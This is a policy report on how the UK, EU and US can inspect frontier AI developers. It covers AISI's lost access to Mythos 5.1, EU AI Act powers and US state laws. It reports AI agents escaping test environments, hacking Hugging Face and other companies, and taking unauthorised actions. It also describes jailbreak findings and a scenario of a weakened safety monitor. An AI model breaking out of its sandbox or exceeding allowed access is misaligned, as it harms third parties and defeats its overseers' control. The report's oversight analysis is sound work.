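The most serious breakdown in AISI's access involved that successor, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026 to approved organisations in the United States. On 9 September, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as the first time the company had bypassed AISI before releasing a model. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners as quickly as possible.

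British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist, but the government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

A fuller explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that the White House had followed the same policy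 with "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The companies released several models around this time, but it is certain only that AISI missed one of them.

| Model | Developer | Release date in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
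|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unconfirmed |

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company answered Kelly's questions about whether AISI had received the models.

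The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with it. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request or on its own initiative. The company had good reason to be careful, since the government had blocked its previous models three months earlier.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Narayan had lobbied for the change, which covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Trump administration and two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

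Narayan told Parliament the next day that Britain had worked with the developers and the US government "to retain access". In his statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he mentioned talks at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. The only model he named as under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had not listed Google among the companies asked to hold models back.

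The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give for the interruption match the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The delay was longer for Mythos 5.1, with 40 days between its release and the news that access would resume. Asked whether the new understanding would last, Narayan told Bloomberg he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

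### What cooperation has achieved

Under the voluntary arrangement, AISI was testing an unreleased Anthropic model within eight months of the Bletchley summit, before the EU's AI Act came into force. Institutes and companies could also change the terms from one test to the next, whereas a statute written in 2023 would have had to define "model", "safeguard" and "release", and might have fitted the models of 2026 badly.

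Institutes have found flaws that companies then fixed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That year the two institutes also found a way around Anthropic's safeguards that was so general that the company redesigned part of the system instead of patching it.

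AISI's figures suggest that safeguards have improved. In a December 2025 report, it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information from the earlier model, and more than seven hours for the later one. The dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI had reported probably contributed to the improvement, though developers also employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to prevent misuse.

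The best argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that it encourages candour. A company that gives testers an unprotected model and a list of known weaknesses hands over material that could be very damaging in a prosecution. If AISI could punish companies, their lawyers would probably want to check everything first, and engineers might stop talking freely to testers. Bank and hospital inspectors also rely mostly on informal requests, but everyone they ask knows that a formal demand can follow.

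Compulsion might not have helped in September 2026 either. The obstacle was partly the American government, and an American company given contradictory orders by Britain and the United States would probably obey the United States. Even if Britain had banned the sale of models that AISI had not tested, Anthropic would have lost no British sales by refusing testing, because it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

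### Who can withdraw access

A company can stop cooperating at any time, or cooperate on some models and not others. In August 2025 TIME reported that Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public, which broke no law. Because an institute needs a company's permission for its next test, it also has to consider how the company will react to its findings, and it might soften its criticism to stay on good terms. AISI's published work shows little sign of this. It reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents only weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, though nothing suggests that Anthropic was retaliating.

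Commentators drew different lessons from the September episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such refusals because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. He thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about safety in general because he considered AISI more capable overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The Next Web, which collected these comments, also suggested that one withheld model might be an isolated decision. The White House request counted against that reading, although the reversal in October gave it some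 support.

Members of Parliament began questioning the arrangement before AISI's loss of access became public. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. She asked in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new laws.

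The government's language became more urgent in November. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

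The passages that Burnham read out were about these dangers, not AISI's right to investigate them. He raised access himself, proposing that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks and could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Such experts would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear reactors if they had a legal right to be in the labs.

For the moment, Burnham still relied on voluntary cooperation. He urged companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The government also put another £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. More money would let AISI test more models, but only those that companies agreed to share.

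### The test case with the company's consent

If someone told AISI that a frontier developer had weakened its monitoring system shortly before a release, AISI could make all four requests in the test case, but the company could legally refuse all of them.

If the company agreed to the best terms that institutes have had so far, AISI would be well equipped for part of the job. It could obtain the model without safeguards and read the monitoring system's reasoning. Its staff could then make the model misbehave in known ways and count how many incidents the old and new versions of the monitor flagged, and how many harmless actions each flagged by mistake. This experiment could show whether the change was a sensible repair, which examiners at a bank or a hospital might struggle to establish from documents alone.

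If engineers weakened the monitor after AISI had received its snapshot, AISI would run the experiment on the stronger version and find nothing wrong. To discover the change, it would need the logs from the company's own use of the model, which developers do not usually include in a pre-release test.

AISI would find it harder still to learn what managers knew. The company might show AISI the engineers' warnings and the minutes, as Anthropic showed internal documents to METR, but it would choose which ones and could prevent AISI from quoting them. AISI could ask to visit the office and speak to the engineers in private, but they could refuse without penalty and would risk their jobs by agreeing.

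If AISI decided that the monitor had become dangerously weak, it could tell the company, warn ministers and perhaps publish its findings. It could not order the company to delay the release or restore the old settings. The company could decline to send AISI its next model.

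## The EU AI Act: documents, access to models and the first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand the documents and model access that AISI can only ask for. Its powers come from the AI Act of 2024, and the part that matters most to frontier developers covers general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Every provider of such a model must, among other things, publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models, assess and reduce the dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The AI Office, a department of the Commission,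 supervises all these providers.

The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access (Reuters, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*, 2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promising to obtain access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if necessary, once the powers started. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but kept the August 2026 date for models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

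### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the developer, before it demands information, asks for access to a model or requires changes. The dialogue is optional, and the Act sets no penalty for a company whose representative is unhelpful.

Article 91 contains the European Commission's main power to demand information. Under the amended text, on the Commission's page *Article 91*, it may demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The power to demand additional information is broad enough to include engineers' messages and the minutes of a release meeting. In its request, the Commission must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

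The company's legal representatives reply, or its lawyers may do so on its behalf, so an engineer's account reaches the Commission only in the form the company chooses. The company remains responsible if the answer is misleading.

EU competition cases suggest what a company could refuse to supply under the AI Act. In Orkem (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and documents, but not to admit that it broke the law. The court protects a company's communications with lawyers only if the lawyers are independent and entitled to practise in Europe. If it applied that rule to the AI Act, an American developer could not withhold advice given by its in-house lawyers, and perhaps not advice given by an American law firm either.

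The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself on two grounds, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office may check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. For a systemic risk investigation, it does not have to request information first. The Commission can ask for access to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, including source code.

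Under Article 93 the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can instead make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

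Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 sets no penalties for individuals.

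Article 78 obliges officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they have finished using it.

### What access to a model includes

The Act left the details of evaluations to a later measure, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. The regulation appears to define access more fully than any of the voluntary agreements between developers and safety institutes.

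The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so a company could not comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, officials may get access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it, which could let them examine how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer.

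Access may include every level the company gives its own employees, and can go further. An evaluator could therefore ask for the weights even if few employees can open them. The American rule for resident nuclear inspectors might not allow such a request. The company must remove any technical restriction that would materially impede the evaluation. The regulation does not mention safeguards against misuse, but a filter that blocked the evaluators' questions about cyberattacks would seem to count as one of these restrictions.

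The Commission may require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the tests might train its model to pass them, or prepare explanations for the results in advance. But security teams use logs to detect intruders, and an unlogged account with access to model weights would be a valuable target for a thief. The regulation does not specify how a company should keep the evaluation confidential and still guard against intruders.

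The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, choosing them from a standing list, from the Scientific Panel or through ordinary public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because the few organisations able to test frontier models have mostly learned to do so by working with the developers.

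The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. Reviewers under the EU arrangement should therefore be more independent than those in British skilled person reviews, if enough qualified people apply.

### Deadlines and urgent orders

The Commission may use all of these powers before it opens a formal case, the procedure that can lead to a fine. If the Commission concludes that a company has probably broken the rules, it sends preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes.

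The company then receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, but may not pass its contents on to the company. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case.

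The Commission may order interim measures before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a provisional finding that the company has broken the Act, and it can use these measures to stop a model from going on the market.

A developer might go to court to challenge the AI Office's power to order interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such measures, and the Act asked the Commission only to set out the details of evaluations and fining procedures. The Commission could rely on Camera Care, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice found that the power to end an infringement implicitly included a power to order interim measures. Until a court decides, the AI Office can issue an urgent order but cannot be sure that it would be upheld.

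### Entry and interviews

Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff, and the European Commission did not add either power in its implementing regulation. The closest power is access to the hosting infrastructure. If a company refused to let weights leave a secure room, evaluators might have to work in that room, but they would be there to study the model and would have no right to search the company's files or interview its staff.

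The omission is notable because earlier EU laws gave the Commission both powers. Regulation 1/2003 governs its investigations of cartels and other breaches of competition law, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms.

| Power | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Article 18 | Article 67 | Article 91 |
| Record an interview with someone who agrees to it | Article 19 | Article 68 | None |
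| Enter business premises | Article 20 | Article 69 | None |
| Question staff during a visit | Article 20 | Article 69 | None |
| Enter a manager's home, with a court's approval | Article 21 | None | None |
| Examine software or algorithms | No separate power | Articles 69 and 72 | Article 92 |

In a competition inspection, officials usually arrive at a company's office without warning. They can copy records, seal rooms overnight and ask any employee to explain a document. If the company resists, the member state must help the officials, with police if necessary, and national law may require a judge's permission first. The judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot decide whether it is necessary. Under Article 21, a home search needs a court's approval and a reasonable suspicion that relevant business records are there.

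The Commission fines companies that obstruct these visits. In 2008 it fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances, an American company, €15.9 million after a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. These are administrative fines, so the Commission does not have to convince a jury, unlike the British prosecutors in the Vishnyak case.

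The Digital Services Act is closer to what an AI inspector would need. During a visit, officials can require explanations of a platform's algorithms, data handling and business practices. The Commission can also order a platform to keep documents. But the strongest powers apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they concern duties under that Act, so they would not let officials investigate how an AI model was trained.

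The AI Act may allow inspectors to enter company premises through its rules on AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, while a model is the component that generates its answers. Article 74 applies the EU's general law on product inspections, Regulation 2019/1020, to AI systems. Article 14 of that regulation requires member states to give their inspectors the power to make unannounced visits and to enter premises that a company uses for business. Under Article 75, the AI Office has the same powers as these inspectors when one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude fit that description. Christoph, writing while legislators were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus, described it as aiming to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of such systems.

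So it is true that officials cannot enter a developer's premises to enforce the rules on models, but it may be possible to enter them to enforce the rules on systems. There are several obstacles to using this route:

- Article 14 tells member states to create powers under their own law. A national inspector can apply to a local judge or call the police, but the AI Office has no national law of its own to rely on.
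- Officials would have to be looking for a breach of the rules on systems, such as the ban on manipulative AI. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, and the detailed duties for those start only in December 2027 at the earliest.
- Article 14 does not include a power to interview anyone.

A court might also hesitate to let the Commission force its way into an office based only on a cross-reference between two regulations, because EU law protects business premises from arbitrary intrusion. If officials used a visit about a chatbot to search for evidence about an unreleased model, the company would have a good argument that they had exceeded their authority.

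### Questions about risk culture

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mentions safety culture, but the Act itself does not. Independent experts drafted the Code with the Commission's support, and it appeared in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it and Meta did not, according to Christoph. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way and should expect more requests for information, according to the Commission's guidelines.

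In the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, people being able to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys finding that employees are comfortable raising concerns. In other examples, staff use the internal reporting channels, managers act on the reports, and the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

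The Commission could request evidence on each example under Article 91. It could ask a signatory for its staff survey, the number of concerns employees raised last year, and the file on each one. It could also ask whether the people who assess a model's risks receive a bonus if the model is released on time. But unlike Dutch bank supervisors, it could not count on being able to check the written answers with junior staff.

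The passage has weaknesses as a basis for enforcement. The indicators are only examples, so a company can drop the survey and cite a different indicator. The Code is also voluntary, so the Commission would have to connect a poor culture to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

In an open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026, campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). English hospital regulators once relied on similar declarations from Stafford Hospital's board.

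### The first requests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) quoted officials the next day as saying that both developers had told the Commission before going public. The AI Office's powers took effect that weekend.

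Reports disagree about when the Commission first used these powers on the two companies. The following dates are reasonably secure.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| By 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests |
| By 24 November | The Commission had put further questions to both |
| By 4 December | Both had replied, and the Commission was assessing the answers |

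The August date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Other reports from that week are consistent with the date. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, and many of the requests dealt with copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she would not name them. She added that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

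OpenAI and Anthropic could have been among those exceptions. Cornelißen notes that on 11 September the Commission had still not confirmed whether either company had received a formal request. The first confirmation appears in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a news agency report of 9 October. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen told the agency that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

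Some later articles date the requests to October, perhaps because Virkkunen revealed them then or because the Commission sent a second set that month. Either way, the two companies received their first requests between 24 August and 9 October.

Besides the incidents, the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In August Virkkunen had also said she wanted to know how developers respond to safety recommendations from outsiders. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. None of the published accounts mentions a demand for internal messages or minutes.

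Neither company's replies are public. Both had earlier given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal cases against the companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 5 December the Commission had not announced a formal case or found that either company had broken the Act.

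A fine may be years away even if a case opens soon. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The AI Office also has few people for this work. It has more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

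### The research exemption

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew public attention to the question in October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises what each side told the broadcaster.

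Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports his view because it excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

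An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, and the text makes no exception for damage outside the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is strongest if the provider later released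 the same model in Europe, or was testing a model it had already released.

The Commission should also find it easier to justify asking about a test than punishing a company for it. Article 92 expressly mentions internal testing as a subject for structured dialogue. Once a model is on sale, the Commission can reasonably argue that it needs the test history to judge whether the developer assessed the risks properly. It would find this harder to argue for a model that the developer never releases. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used only internally may still count as being on the market if it is essential to a service for customers or affects people's rights, but no court has applied this to a frontier model.

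If Scannell is right, the AI Office has no authority over models before release, when they may have few safeguards and the company's staff are still learning what the models can do. If the Commission is right, developers could be fined for accidents they reported voluntarily, and might report less. Congress or Parliament could avoid this dispute by stating in a future law whether an inspector may examine models before release.

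### Staff and servers outside Europe

Most of the engineers, computers and records that the Commission would want to examine are in the United States. International law bars it from sending officials to inspect an office in San Francisco without American consent, whatever powers EU legislation gives it. The same limit applies to competition inspectors, who search a company's European offices.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative must keep the technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office can also write to the representative to demand records that the company keeps in California, and a false reply can lead to a fine based on worldwide sales.

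Regulators can also use a company's European office to reach files held abroad. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under a law on foreign subsidies. It demanded emails from accounts on servers in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, and the court's president refused. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a company cannot withhold data from an inspection simply by storing it outside the EU. The Commission would still need a power to inspect AI developers before it could do the same to them.

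Fines are harder to collect from companies with no presence in Europe. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece had each already fined it €20 million. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, disputed the regulators' authority over it. American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' penalties.

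OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than Clearview because they have European subsidiaries and many European customers. On 11 September, Regnier reminded developers that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models. The threat has less force if the company has not released the model in Europe, as with Mythos 5.1, or if European governments and businesses depend on the model. The American government could also tell a developer not to hand over what the Commission demands. It has already asked companies to hold models back from AISI.

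### The test case under the AI Act

Suppose the frontier developer sells its models in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice, and is headquartered in California. The AI Office hears about the weakened monitoring system a week after the release, perhaps through its whistleblower channel.

It could not enter the headquarters. If it suspected that the developer's chatbot broke the rules on AI systems, it might be able to visit a European office under those rules, but the monitoring team probably does not work there.

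The AI Office also could not compel the engineers to give an interview, but they could contact it themselves. Since August 2026, the EU whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an engineer in California would need legal advice about whether it could protect her job.

The Commission could demand the messages, the minutes and the logs under Article 91, but the company's lawyers would conduct the search. If they left out the warning, the Commission might never find out, though a whistleblower who had kept a copy could expose the company to a large fine. Article 91 does not expressly empower the Commission to order a company to preserve its messages, so some could disappear before the request arrived.

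The Commission's strongest power would be access to the model itself. It could ask for the same level of access as employees and, without the company watching, compare how the monitor performed before and after the change. But it would have to consult the member states and, unless it was investigating a systemic risk, first show that the written answers were insufficient.

The Code might make the case easier to prove. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. If the developer had relied on the old monitoring system in its report and then weakened that system, the Commission could compare the report with the weakened system without deciding whether the engineers were right about the danger.

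To act quickly, the Commission would need to order interim measures and defend them in court. The ordinary procedure is much slower. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and the Commission was still assessing the company's answers in December. By then, OpenAI had released several new models.

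## United States: state laws, federal bills and constitutional limits

The United States has jurisdiction over the offices and staff that the European Commission cannot reach, but no American law gives officials a standing right to inspect a frontier developer's safety work. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, comes closest to doing so.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Section 705, now 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the president collect information from any person, require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". These powers cover entry, questioning and documents, and "property" might include an AI model.

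The conditions are fairly light. The president must judge the information necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act, which concerns national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. A witness may bring a lawyer. If someone defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance. Wilful refusal carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, but the powers in section 705, as worded, last for two years after the Act lapses.

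The Commerce Department has mainly used section 705 to make manufacturers answer surveys about their supply chains. In October 2023 President Biden applied the Act to AI through Executive Order 14110. Companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 calculations had to report their plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order did not provide for visits or sworn interviews.

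The Commerce Department began demanding these reports in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026). The reporting duty ended, but section 705 did not change, so a president could revive the duty with another order.

Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 but chose a voluntary scheme instead. An earlier draft of his order asked for 90 days with a model before release, and the final version cut this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but told Newsday that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". But companies no longer had to report anything, and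 the public could not see the terms on which they took part. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the terms.

### Subpoenas

A subpoena is an order to produce documents or to testify. Many American authorities can issue one to an AI company, as they can to any other business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can also order companies to file special reports on how they operate, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships.

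Congressional committees can issue subpoenas too, and the attorneys general of California and New York can use them to investigate breaches of state law. The recipient can normally ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand before complying. Officials can also investigate only matters within their legal authority. The FTC, for example, could investigate whether a company deceived its customers about safety, but it has no general mandate to judge whether a monitoring system is good enough.

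### California and New York

California came close to requiring audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report and given the attorney general the full version on request.

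Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, follows this pattern. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

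SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models above the same computing threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish, follow and annually review a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal model use. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

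New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

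Neither law lets an official enter an office or question staff, and neither contains a general right to demand internal messages or minutes. SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law gives nobody an express right to read it. The RAISE Act as New York legislators first passed it let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol, almost unredacted, on request. The amended Act relies more on what companies choose to write. The new office can make rules, which may eventually require more information. Nobody has yet tested whether the office could use the financial regulator's general subpoena powers.

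A state attorney general who suspects a breach can still issue an ordinary subpoena. But a company writes its own framework, so it can limit what counts as a breach by promising little. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

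State legislators are reconsidering audits. A new California bill would put independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier developers but had passed none of them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who should examine the models and when.

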